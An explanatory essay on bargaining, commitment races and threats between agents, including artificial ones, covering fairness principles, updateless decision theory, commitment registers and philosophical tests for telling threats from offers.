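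For comparison, the researchers ran the same kind of test on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and on a coin game with only one obvious way to cooperate. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in these games, including those trained with a second learning method that wasn't given an explicit principle. In the bargaining games, agents that had settled on different outcomes during training did badly when paired with each other.

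Agents that accept either principle check whether a partner's odd behaviour would make sense under the other one. If so, they pick a principle again at random instead of punishing. This raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player is flexible. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one always ends up following the stubborn agent's principle, which gives everyone a reason to be stubborn.

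Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Suppose that two players are in equilibrium whenever they both follow the same one of the two principles. Then a player whose principle differs from their partner's can't get more than they would by adopting the partner's principle, because otherwise two players who shared that principle would not be in equilibrium. In the division of 10 units, player 1 can get at most 5 from a partner who follows the Nash solution, and player 2 can get at most 3.75 from a partner who follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Together they get at most 8.75, so at least 1.25 units are wasted. Agents can avoid this waste only by adopting policies that others can exploit.

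These were small games, and the agents knew each other's payoffs. The researchers also chose the training settings that worked best for agents trained together, without considering how they would perform with agents they had not trained with. No replication appears to have been published. Later experiments have studied bargaining between language models, but without setting two explicit principles against each other. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models negotiated as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. They agreed easily, but seldom efficiently. Claude reached efficient agreements most often, but only 21.2 per cent of the time, and it reached ones that were also fairly even just over 8 per cent of the time. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that simulated drivers agreed in 750 of 1,080 trials, generally more often when their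 objectives stressed fairness than when both were aggressive. This fits the idea that objectives affect whether bargaining succeeds, but it does not test whether two different ideas of fairness are enough to make it fail.

### Meeting below both fair points

In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed that an agent accept an unfair bargain only if the other side loses by it too. The rule is meant to make the agent flexible without making it exploitable. In clarifications to *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, he describes how two parties could apply it. Each lists the outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both parties, but the party that wrote the list loses more. In his example, a list starts at 100 each, then goes to 98 for the writer and 99 for the other party, then to 96 and 98. The parties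 settle on the best outcome that both lists allow.

In Yudkowsky's example, for every unit a player gives up, the other player loses half a unit. If both players use that rate when dividing 10 units, player 1 gets 3.75 and player 2 gets 2.5. They lose less if they penalise each other less. Stuart Armstrong, a commenter, proposed removing the penalty, so that each player gets what the other thinks it deserves.

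| How they settle the claims of 6.25 and 5 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 0 | 0 |
| Lists, other loses 0.5 for each unit given up | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Lists, other loses 0.1 for each unit given up | 4.86 | 3.61 |
| Player 2 answers by the probabilistic rule | Just under 5 | Just under 3 |
| Armstrong's variant | 5 | 3.75 |

Armstrong's variant reaches exactly the limit that Stastny and colleagues later derived. Its weakness is that each party can set the other's payoff without affecting its own. Player 1 receives 5 whether it allows player 2 a payoff of 3.75 or 1, so it could cut player 2's share out of spite, or threaten to do so to get a better deal. Even a tiny penalty for shrinking the other's share would remove this temptation for a party that cares only about its own payoff.

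Yudkowsky has another reason for wanting a real penalty. Some people may accept unfair offers. If asking for more carries no penalty with everyone else, even one such person in the population gives everyone a reason to adopt a greedier idea of fairness. When two people who have done so meet, they waste much of what they could have gained. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh what greedy people gain from the few who give in.

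The penalty also has to work when the other party can trade with someone else. Yudkowsky notes that a seller can't penalise a buyer who wants an unfairly low price just by selling them half as much. The buyer could get the other half from another seller on the same terms and end up with the full amount at the low price.

In this proposal, Yudkowsky assumes that each party already has a notion of fairness, and asks only how parties with different notions can still cooperate. He doesn't define fairness himself because payoffs have no common unit, so the numbers alone give no reason to treat 12 for one party as equal to 12 for another.

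### Why a party might not take part

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that such a procedure avoids conflict without rewarding larger demands if both parties agree to use it. But DiGiovanni objects that one of them may do better by refusing, and imagines two artificial agents with different values, Friendly and Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down if there were no procedure, and doesn't consider conflict very bad. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst outcome can no longer happen and may demand more, so Clippy refuses.

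The same can happen in the division of 10 units. Suppose player 1 expects 5 from Armstrong's variant, because player 2 can safely insist on its own claim. If player 1 stays out and demands 6.25, both get nothing unless player 2 accepts. Player 1 therefore does better by staying out if it thinks the chance that player 2 would accept is above 80 per cent. It could be wrong about this, and if it stays out and player 2 refuses, both get nothing.

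Friendly could promise not to demand more with the procedure than it would have demanded without it. DiGiovanni thinks this promise would be unusually hard to make credible, because Clippy would have to verify how Friendly would have behaved in a situation that never arose. It also matters whether Friendly would take Clippy's decision to join as a sign that Clippy fears conflict.

Player 2 can also defend itself by applying the probabilistic rule to anyone who stays out. It would then accept the demand for 6.25 slightly less than 80 per cent of the time, and player 1 would gain nothing by staying out. But this deters player 1 only if player 1 adapts its demand to player 2's policy, and DiGiovanni sees no good reason to count on that. Player 2 refuses to adapt its own policy to player 1's demand to avoid being exploited, and player 1 may refuse to adapt for the same reason. If both refuse,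 they can lock in incompatible demands.

The defence would also work if almost all capable agents adopted a fair policy of their own accord. DiGiovanni doubts this too. Agents that share a decision theory can still describe the same problem differently or rely on different evidence about whom they face. The best way to bargain also depends on the other bargainers, so agents that have dealt with different populations may learn different methods. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be the exception, since more counterparts will accept a fair demand, and grants for the sake of argument that all agents who want a symmetric solution would choose the same one. But the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both symmetric, and if two parties sincerely follow different ones, their claims can add up to 11.25 units when only 10 are available.

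## When both sides commit before seeing the other's commitment

Parties that commit to incompatible claims often do so because neither saw the other's claim in time. *The Commitment Races problem* explains why they may prefer not to learn of each other's commitments. A party gains if its opponent learns of its commitment while still free to adapt. Once the party learns that its opponent has committed, it can only choose its best response to that commitment. Each party therefore has a reason to commit early, while it knows little.

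### What counts as first

The order of commitments in such a race depends on when each agent learns of the other's commitment, not on the clock. Kokotajlo pictures each agent on its own timeline, along which it learns about the other and makes choices. At any point, it gives way to the commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose the threatener signs its contract on Monday, and on Tuesday the target, which has heard nothing, binds itself to refuse. Signing first gains the threatener nothing, and it carries out the threat. Suppose instead that on Monday the threatener correctly predicts that the target will bind itself on Tuesday. The target's commitment then comes first, although the target acts later, because the threatener knows about the commitment and makes no threat.

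An agent can also learn about commitments just by thinking. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, notes that predicting what an opponent might do is a rough way of observing it. A driver in Chicken who concludes that the other will keep going has a reason to swerve. If the other driver can foresee this, that driver has a reason to keep going. So the first driver may want to commit before thinking any further.

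Even intelligent agents who see where this leads have a reason not to wait. Kokotajlo compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a growing pot, which ends the game, or leave it for the other. Both would gain by letting the pot grow, but each does better by stopping just before the other does, so by backward induction the first player should stop at once. In the same way, all parties would gain if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. They weigh this against the value of thinking longer, but they still commit sooner than would otherwise be best, and may be less wise at that moment than they later become. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she could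 have made any commitment she liked.

Philosophers had already found a version of the problem in Chicken. Edward McClennen argued that standard game theory's assumptions would lead a player to choose as if it moved first and the opponent then responded. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, agrees that choosing this way is foolish, because both drivers crash, but denies that game theory leads to it. The standard requirement is that a strategy do at least as well as any alternative against the opponent's best reply to that strategy, with the reply held fixed. The foolish requirement compares how well each strategy does against the opponent's best reply to it, so the reply can change with the strategy.

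In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver facing someone who swerves gets 5 by keeping going and 0 by swerving. A driver facing someone who keeps going gets −100 by keeping going and −1 by swerving. The standard requirement allows either action, since keeping going is better against a driver who swerves and swerving is better against one who keeps going. Under the foolish requirement, both drivers must keep going because 5 is greater than −1.

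Gibbard traces the mistake to confusing two kinds of conditional. A driver who trusts the other to work out what is rational can accept that if it is going to keep going, the other expects it to. But this doesn't imply that if it were to keep going, the other would have expected this and swerved. Gibbard compares the driver to someone who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and will be paid only after ticking the correct total on a list. Being good at arithmetic, the winner can accept that if they are going to tick $130, the total is $130. But they would be silly to tick $130 for that reason, because ticking a number doesn't change the sum.

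A functional decision theorist would say that an accurate prediction, unlike the sum, varies with the decision it predicts. That is a reason to keep going against a driver who is predicting and adapting, but not against one who has deliberately avoided predicting anything.

### The same reason on both sides

A target that refuses everyone hopes that threateners will find out and leave it alone. A threatener has a similar reason to threaten everyone, since it hopes that targets will find out and pay. A functional decision theorist pays a threatener who would have made the threat regardless of the target's policy, which gives threateners a reason to commit to making threats regardless.

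Suppose a selective threatener threatens only targets that would concede, while an indiscriminate one threatens everyone and always carries out its threat if refused. The results below use the payoffs from the demand for 4 units and list the target's payoff first.

| Target's policy | Selective threatener | Indiscriminate threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes to every credible threat | −4 and 4 | −4 and 4 |
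| Concedes only to indiscriminate threateners | 0 and 0 | −4 and 4 |
| Refuses everyone | 0 and 0 | −10 and −1 |

Against either kind of threatener, the target does at least as well by conceding only to indiscriminate threateners as by following any other policy in the table. But a threatener who knows that targets behave this way would rather be indiscriminate, and get 4 instead of 0. A target that foresees this would rather refuse everyone, because threateners who know that it does would rather be selective. If the threatener commits to being indiscriminate and the target commits to refusing everyone, each without seeing the other's choice, the threatener gets −1 and the target gets −10.

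This is the symmetry objection to policies of refusal. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* also raises it against fair demands in bargaining. The objection is that refusal deters only opponents who don't reason this way, though DiGiovanni doesn't claim that opponents always reason this way.

### Two updateless drivers

An agent that follows updateless decision theory doesn't have to race to commit, because it can later do whatever it would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni grants, for the sake of argument, that agents can behave this way and convince others that they do. They could then avoid some foolish commitments, such as those they would make only because they hadn't considered a harmless and useful fact. But knowing the other side's demand is not harmless, because an agent that adapts to a demand gives the other side a reason to raise it. Two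 updateless agents therefore ignore each other's demands, which puts them back in a game of Chicken where both choose at once.

If the other driver swerves with probability q, then under Samin's payoffs a driver who keeps going gets 5q − 100(1 − q) on average, and one who swerves gets −(1 − q). Keeping going is better if q is above 99/104, or about 95.2 per cent.

| Confidence that the other will swerve | Average from keeping going | Average from swerving |
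|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5.5 | −0.1 |
| 95% | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 96% | 0.8 | −0.04 |
| 99% | 3.95 | −0.01 |

If two drivers are each 96 per cent confident that the other will swerve, both will keep going and each will get −100. An updateless driver that has settled on keeping going whatever happens won't swerve even if it sees the other throw out their steering wheel. It chose that policy because a driver known to swerve in response would encourage others to throw out their wheels.

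The drivers' confidence may even be accurate. Suppose that in a large population, 96 of every 100 drivers believe there is a 90 per cent chance that the other driver will swerve, and so they swerve themselves. The other four believe the chance is 96 per cent, and keep going. These four are right about the population and do better on average than the drivers who swerve. But one in 25 of the drivers they meet also keeps going, and then both crash.

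This couldn't happen if all the drivers had the same beliefs and knew it. If they were all 96 per cent confident that the other driver wouldn't keep going, they would all keep going, and they would all be wrong. The only shared belief that could be correct is a 99/104 chance that the other driver won't keep going. Each driver would then be indifferent between keeping going and not, and if each kept going five times in 104, they would crash about once in 430 meetings. DiGiovanni argues that updateless agents won't necessarily start with the same beliefs.

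Soto thinks no decision theory is likely to remove the trade-off between acting on new information and keeping a choice independent of it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask an agent for $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. But an agent that learns the coin landed heads, and acts on that, won't pay. Learning usually helps an agent act well, but here the agent does better if its choice doesn't depend on what it learns. In Chicken, a driver that learns what the other will do and responds to it can avoid a crash, but responding also gives the other driver power over its choice.

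Soto argues that an agent can't have both advantages by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. That decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned, so others could still influence it. If the decision didn't depend on those facts, the agent would be updateless. An agent can be updateless about some matters and not others, but it has to choose which ones before it knows what it would be ignoring. Soto quotes Abram Demski, who describes the meeting of two updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

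### The optimists' case

Yudkowsky and Samin think that sensible agents would not end up in this position. Threatening someone who will refuse brings only a loss, so a sensible agent doesn't commit to it. It doesn't matter who committed first, since a threatener able to consider the target's policy should have done so before committing.

Samin made this argument in a discussion of DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), which proposes research on commitments that limit the damage of conflict. Samin expects that smart agents that use a policy-based theory will solve the problem with the probabilistic rule, without special arrangements for bargaining.

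DiGiovanni quotes a writer named Udell, who adds that an agent could beat a firm refuser in a commitment race only "by accident", by committing before it understood why commitment is valuable. According to Soto, Yudkowsky also expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to reach an outcome that neither could improve on without making the other worse off.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) offers a more detailed solution. It considers superintelligences so far apart that they can deal with each other only by simulating each other. It argues that they are under no time pressure, because each has to commit before examining the other's commitments but can think for as long as it likes first. An agent also can't easily profit by turning itself into something that makes a demand and can't respond to anything, because the other side can make its own commitment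 before looking at the demand. Each side therefore has to choose an ultimatum that is likely to be compatible with one it hasn't seen.

The same essay proposes that each side claim about half of the pie and attach a graded punishment in case the claims overlap. Suppose both claim 51 per cent. Each then destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment triggers a smaller one in return, and the shares settle at 47 per cent each. The additional punishment serves the same purpose as the penalty in Yudkowsky's lists of acceptable outcomes. Without it, a party would lose nothing by claiming 70 per cent in case the other turned out to be a pushover.

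The scheme wastes three times the overlap between the claims. If both sides claim 51 per cent, the claims overlap by 2 points and 6 points are wasted. If both claim 60 per cent, each gets 20, and if both claim two thirds, nothing is left. The scheme therefore wastes little when misjudgements are small, and the essay predicts that superintelligences will make only small ones.

### What the threatener expected beforehand

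DiGiovanni replied to Samin that the argument relies on what the threatener would know only after committing. Committing against a target known to refuse is irrational, but the threatener may have committed when it expected the target to follow some other policy. In the demand for 4 units, a threatener that can't see the target's policy gains on average if it thinks the chance of a concession is above one in five. If it thinks three in ten targets would concede, it commits because it expects to gain half a unit. If the target then refuses, both will regret the result.

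Conceding occasionally protects the target even less against such a threatener than refusing every time. A target that concedes 19 per cent of the time makes threats only slightly unprofitable. Suppose that most targets do this but a few always concede, and the threatener can't tell them apart. Threatening is then profitable if more than about one in 80 targets always concede. If the other targets always refused, it would be profitable only if more than one in five always conceded.

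Samin could respond that a well-informed threatener would have known it would probably meet a refuser. This is true if nearly all targets refuse and threateners know it. But in a race the parties commit before they are well informed, because becoming informed weakens their position. Udell's remark that a successful bully wins only by accident doesn't help the target, who suffers the same harm even if the threatener committed for a bad reason.

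DiGiovanni also doubts that greater intelligence solves the problem. Intelligence helps when agents agree on the outcome they want and only need a way to reach it, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each can commit to cooperate if the other does. But in bargaining, the obstacle is that the agents want different outcomes. Soto observes that as an agent gets better at understanding games, the agents it faces may also become more complicated. Soto thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

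The 2025 essay's author soon became less confident, first because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent might add an exception to its commitment and give in to any rock with an ultimatum that became a rock before learning of the exception. If agents adopt this exception, becoming a rock in ignorance of it is a winning strategy, and the race resumes. The harm is easy to miss because the exception doesn't reward anyone for becoming a rock in response to it. The exception is much like the policy of conceding only to indiscriminate threateners.

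A commenter on the essay defended refusing even a rock, arguing that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become one, so it doesn't matter that the rock itself can't respond. If most rocks were once greedy decision makers, others will come to suspect all rocks, and becoming one will stop working as a disguise. This is a good reply where the earlier decision depended on how people were expected to treat rocks, but it fails where the threatener never considered the question or guessed wrong.

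### What could break the symmetry

Each side can argue in the same way for ignoring the other's policy, but differences in their situations may favour one of them.

The worse the crash, the more confident each driver in Samin's game must be before it keeps going. When a crash gives each driver −100, it has to be more than 95 per cent confident, but at −10 about 64 per cent would be enough. In the demand for 4 units, much less confidence can lead to disaster. Suppose the threatener thinks the target has a 25 per cent chance of paying, and the target thinks that 65 per cent of threateners do not threaten refusers. The threatener expects to gain a quarter of a unit by committing, while the target expects to lose 3.5 units by refusing and 4 by conceding. Both therefore commit, and the threatener carries out the threat, although neither was especially confident or reckless.

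Similarity between the parties also favours caution, at least in Chicken. If a driver is 96 per cent confident that the other will swerve, but sees a 1 per cent chance that the other is reasoning identically and will make the same choice, that chance is enough to make swerving better under evidential or functional decision theory. But two agents can follow the same decision theory without reasoning alike, as DiGiovanni argues about bargaining. A threatener and a target are also harder to see as copies of each other, because they face different choices.

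Targets have an advantage because they need to know less than threateners do. A target can decide to refuse everyone without knowing that any particular threatener exists. A threatener has to find a target and learn what it has and what would hurt it. In the process, the threatener is likely to learn something about how the target responds to threats, in which case the target committed first in Kokotajlo's sense. The advantage is limited because a threatener can know what a target fears without knowing whether it would give in, and one that wants to threaten indiscriminately can avoid finding out.

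Threateners have an advantage if they lose little by carrying out a threat, because they can then come out ahead even if they misjudge most of their targets. DiGiovanni notes that evolution tends to favour creatures that care about symmetrical notions of fairness. But an agent with unusual values might mind conflict very little, and artificial agents could have very unusual values.

Human experience seems to support the optimists, since serious threats and destructive fights are fairly rare. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why this might not carry over to artificial agents. An artificial agent could bind itself by altering its own code, whereas people can rarely bind themselves for life at will. It might be better able to prove its commitment, and harder to retaliate against. It might also care less about its reputation if a single threat were devastating enough or if it didn't expect to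 meet other powerful agents. And people do sometimes make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

Selection over time could favour either agents that commit or agents that adapt. Soto compares committing on one's initial beliefs to staking everything on a bet that looks good on average. A gambler who keeps doing this can be ruined. The accurate drivers who kept going earned 0.8 per meeting on average, but if a crash removed a driver for good, only 13 per cent of them would survive fifty meetings. Agents that always adapt survive their encounters but may lose most of what they have to agents that don't. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

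None of this shows that one side should always give way. The reasons for restraint are strongest when both sides would suffer terribly and have a lot in common. They are weak when the threatener has little to lose and much to gain, which is the case that matters most to a target.

### Reconsidering with an open mind

Parties that have committed too early might still avoid disaster if they can reconsider without becoming easy to exploit. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin study agents that committed before some relevant possibility had occurred to them. A closed-minded agent keeps its policy when it discovers the possibility. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the beginning, then switches to whichever remaining policy looks best given that starting probability. It still doesn't use the other party's behaviour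 as evidence, so it remains updateless in that respect.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first and swerves only if it foresees that she will keep going no matter what. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after it keeps going, and −10 if they crash. She adopts a policy of never swerving and expects the predictor to swerve, but it keeps going. She then realizes that some predictors might be "crazy" and keep going whatever she does.

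Let c be the probability that Alice should have assigned at the outset to the predictor being crazy. A policy of never swerving was then worth −10c on average, because only a crazy predictor would have crashed into her. A policy of swerving whenever the predictor keeps going was worth −1, because an ordinary predictor would have exploited it. The open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above one tenth. If c is one half, her policy is worth −1 under the revised beliefs, while the closed-minded policy is worth −5.

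But an ordinary predictor can foresee this and keep going to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she will swerve and get −1. If she had been closed-minded, this predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a cautious kind of open-mindedness, in which the agent refuses to revise its policy if doing so would let others exploit it in this way. The cautious Alice always keeps going, so she crashes whenever she meets a predictor that really is crazy. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can both be best by the agent's revised beliefs and protect the agent from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised beliefs, and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

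Open-mindedness could help two bargainers who had each sworn to punish unfair demands without realising that a reasonable opponent might have a different idea of fairness. It doesn't help the two drivers, because each had already considered that the other might keep going and had given it a probability of 4 per cent. Neither has a new possibility to consider that would change that estimate.

Another danger is that open-minded agents would choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that one reason is that others might find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. Agents would then have much the same reason to close their minds early as they had to commit early.

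### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposed repair changes how commitments are made public instead of how agents reason. Parties would register their commitments in one place, which could be a computer network such as Ethereum or an international body, under these rules:

- A commitment binds only after a fixed waiting period.
- Before the period ends, the party files a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it, and reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who finds out the decision early can cancel the commitment, so a party can't safely reveal it to put pressure on the other side.
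- A party can make its decision depend on another party's decision only if the other party's waiting period ends first.

Suppose a driver in a game of Chicken gets 10 if only the other driver swerves, −20 for swerving, and −100 in a crash. Alice registers a commitment to keep going after one second, and Bob, who hasn't yet seen it, registers the same commitment a second later. Without a delay, they would crash. With a one-minute waiting period, Bob has time to see that their commitments clash and file a sealed decision to withdraw his if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. Alice can't see this decision, so filing a tougher one wouldn't influence her. Whatever she files, Bob therefore does at least as well with this decision as with any other. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her commitment and gets 10, while Bob gets −20.

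Another rule lets the parties improve on this. Bob can register a new commitment to stop his car, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 unit if she stops too. He can then let her earlier decision depend on whether he keeps the new commitment. If she accepts, she gets 11 and he gets −1.

The delay prevents the crash, but the parties still have every reason to register first, before they have thought much. Alice gained 30 units more than Bob by registering one second earlier. A party that expects to be second also has a reason to bind itself somewhere else, where no waiting period applies. The rules therefore work only if nearly everyone uses the same register or finds commitments made elsewhere hard to believe. A party might also get around the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted intermediary to seal and file it. And someone who wants a reputation for ruthlessness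 may refuse to withdraw even when second, accepting a crash now to make later opponents give way.

The register can delay only commitments that parties make through it. An updateless agent that has always intended to keep going has nothing to register, and may not have told anyone about that intention.

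## Telling a threat from a warning, an offer or an accident

A target that has resolved to refuse threats still has to recognise them. "Pay or lose the house" could come from an extortionist or from a bank, and someone who refuses both may deter the extortionist but will lose the house to the bank. The wording doesn't distinguish a threat from other proposals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion gives the example of a robber and a drug company, who could both say "your money or your life".

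### Three tests

Schelling calls an announcement a threat if the speaker would plainly prefer not to carry it out when the time came, and a warning if the speaker would want to carry it out anyway. Telling a trespasser "I will call the police" is a warning, while telling them "I will shoot" is a threat. A warning can help both sides by preventing an outcome that neither wants.

In the running example, the threatener would rather walk away than follow through, so its demand is a threat. Once it has signed a contract that penalises backing down, it prefers to follow through. Schelling observes that a message sent after such a commitment is in effect a warning. A target that refused only threats in this strict sense would therefore give in to anyone who had committed beforehand. The test is useful to a target only if the target applies it to what the speaker preferred before taking steps to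 be convincing.

In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick looked instead at the effect on the target. As Kiener summarizes this approach in *Coercion*, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. Both are measured from a baseline, which Nozick describes as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The test compares this baseline with whichever of the two outcomes the target likes less. A robber's victim would normally keep both wallet and health, so being hurt for keeping the wallet is worse than the baseline, and the robber is making a threat. A customer who doesn't pay a travel agent gets no holiday, which is no worse than the baseline because people don't normally get free holidays, so the agent is making an offer.

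A third test asks whether the speaker would have acted the same way towards a target known to refuse. If not, the speaker acted only to influence the target. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, an online essay, similarly suggested asking what the speaker would do if it didn't think the target responded to incentives. Another commenter objected that this doesn't specify how the target behaves, since someone who doesn't respond to incentives might respond to random numbers instead. Asking about a known refuser avoids this problem because it specifies what the target does.

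*Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion as threatening to make someone worse off than a default unless they hand over resources such as money or time. The default might be what the threatener would do if it were simply pursuing its own interests, though the essay calls the notion vague.

### A lender, a shop, a strike and a boulder

Suppose a borrower stops paying, and the lender sends a letter saying it will repossess the house. Repossessing and selling the house would bring in $200,000 and cost $30,000, so the lender would gain by doing it, and would do it even if it knew the borrower would never pay. Borrowers who don't pay their loans usually lose their houses, so repossession is no worse for the borrower than the baseline. By all three tests, the letter isn't a threat.

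If the house is now worth only $20,000, the lender loses $10,000 by repossessing it. By Schelling's test the letter becomes a threat, although the baseline hasn't changed. The result of the third test depends on the lender's reasons. A lender that repossesses to keep its other borrowers paying will do so even when it knows a borrower will refuse to pay, so refusing only gets the borrower evicted. Similarly, Samin thinks that agents with a policy-based decision theory would pay their rent because the landlord would otherwise evict them to get rent from someone else.

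A shop has paid $4 for an item and says it will not sell for less than $8. A customer offers $6. If nobody else is likely to buy the item, the shop would rather take the $6 than lose the sale, so its announcement is a threat by Schelling's test. It is also a threat by the third test, because the shop would sell for $6 to someone it knew would never pay more. But a customer who leaves with nothing is no worse off than one who never came in, so by Nozick's test the shop is making an offer.

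That changes if the shop charged $6 last week and customers expected to pay it again. Harry Frankfurt thought this counted against Nozick's baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes his example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, yet the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the speaker's contribution. Without the merchant there would be no goods at any price, so a higher price is still an offer.

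Sellers can also make the cheaper option worse on purpose. A commenter on the blackmail essay mentions nineteenth-century railway companies that fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches so that passengers would buy second-class tickets. Many people resent this, although a passenger in third class is still better off than one with no train.

Strikers normally lose wages, so a strike notice is a threat by Schelling's test unless the workers have better jobs to go to. It is also a threat by the third test if they wouldn't strike against an employer known never to give in. By Nozick's test, it is a threat if judged against what the employer expects, because a strike is worse than work continuing at the old wage. But workers whose contract has expired owe no work, so they can say that they are offering it at a new price. Another commenter notes that when firefighters strike, the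 union and city hall each accuse the other of endangering the public.

A driver sees a boulder rolling towards the car and swerves. The boulder has no preferences and makes no demand. According to Kiener, almost all theorists hold that only people or groups can coerce, not mere circumstances.

| Case | Would the speaker rather not act? | Is the target worse off than the baseline? | Would the speaker spare a known refuser? |
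|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, valuable house | No | No, given the terms of the loan | No |
| Lender, nearly worthless house | Yes | No, given the terms of the loan | Not if other borrowers are watching |
| Shop refusing $6 | Yes, if nobody else will buy | No, unless $6 was the expected price | Yes, if nobody else will buy |
| Strike | Yes, unless the workers have better jobs | Yes if work was expected, no if none was owed | Yes, unless other employers are watching |
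| Rolling boulder | It has no preferences | Nobody has proposed anything | No |

### Choosing a baseline

Nozick knew that "expected" could mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day, and who one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

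Michael Gorr thought that if preferences matter when the two baselines differ, they should always matter. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on this view a company threatens people when it cuts them off for not paying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr also accepted that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television, Smith coerces Jones by proposing to stop for a fee. A target that refused everything Gorr counts as coercive could deal with few people.

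A moral baseline, which compares a proposal with what the target is entitled to, can fail to count blackmail as a threat. Someone who threatens to report your crime to the police has a right to report it, and you aren't entitled to their silence. Kiener reports that some theorists therefore also treat a proposal as illegitimate if it ties a legitimate act to an undue demand. Under Schelling's test, the proposal is already a threat if reporting the crime would gain the blackmailer nothing and take some trouble. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer allowed several baselines and chose between them according to what was at issue. That suits a court deciding whether a contract is valid, but a target deciding whether to refuse still has to know which baseline fits that decision.

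The third test also depends on a baseline, though less obviously. If a lender had known from the beginning that a borrower would never repay, it wouldn't have made the loan and there would be no house to repossess. So the lender, like the extortionist, would have spared a known refuser. The two differ in how the refuser fares. If a loan is worth 3 units to a borrower who repays it, a borrower known to refuse gets 0 instead of 3, while a target known to refuse extortion gets 0 instead of −4.

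Commenters on the blackmail essay drew much the same distinction. They were responding to its question of why the default should matter when a target who faces a demand can no longer be left alone. One commenter answered that a blackmailer whose victims pay will put more effort into finding secrets, and a trader whose customers pay will stock more of what they want. Another said that a victim would like the threatener to pick someone else, while a customer would like to be picked.

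For a policy of refusal, the relevant baseline is therefore what the target would get from people who know the policy. This baseline suits deterrence better than one based on what is normal or what is owed, but it can conflict with both. *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If a selfish person would not normally help, such a law is technically extortion. Most people still support it because they are better off living under it.

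### The same demand, received by two farmers

Ada and Ben farm in different valleys, and each has a neighbour who runs a pump that also keeps the farmer's field dry. The neighbour has never charged for this, but now demands 4 units and will otherwise switch the pump off. The farmer would then lose 10 units because the field would flood, and the neighbour would lose 1 unit because of minor damage to their own land. These are the payoffs of the running example.

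Ada has had a dry field for years without paying, and takes that as the baseline. Compared with that, the neighbour is proposing to make her worse off, so she treats the demand as a threat and refuses. Ben reasons that nobody ever promised to pump his land and that he is being asked to pay 4 units for a service worth 10, so he accepts. Frankfurt's subtraction baseline supports Ben's view, since without the neighbour there would be no pump.

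If both neighbours are committed, Ada loses 10 units and her neighbour loses 1, while Ben loses 4 and his neighbour gains 4. Yet Ada and Ben have the same policy of refusing threats and accepting reasonable offers.

The other two tests support Ada. Her neighbour would rather keep pumping than stop, and wouldn't have asked for payment if it had known she would refuse. But both results depend on the neighbour's fuel bill, which she can't see. If fuel has become so expensive that the neighbour would be 1 unit better off with the pump turned off, it would stop pumping even if it knew she would refuse. Refusing then leaves Ada 6 units worse off than paying, and deters nobody. Two farmers who agreed on a test could still act in opposite ways if they estimated the fuel bill differently.

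The neighbour may also sincerely think that 4 units is a fair price. In that case, Ada's field floods even though neither of them set out to exploit the other.

### Boulders that somebody pushed

The exception for rocks, which restarted the commitment race, rewarded agents for becoming rocks. Commenters on the blackmail essay noticed that threateners would similarly gain by becoming sadists if a threat counted as an offer whenever the speaker would have enjoyed carrying it out.

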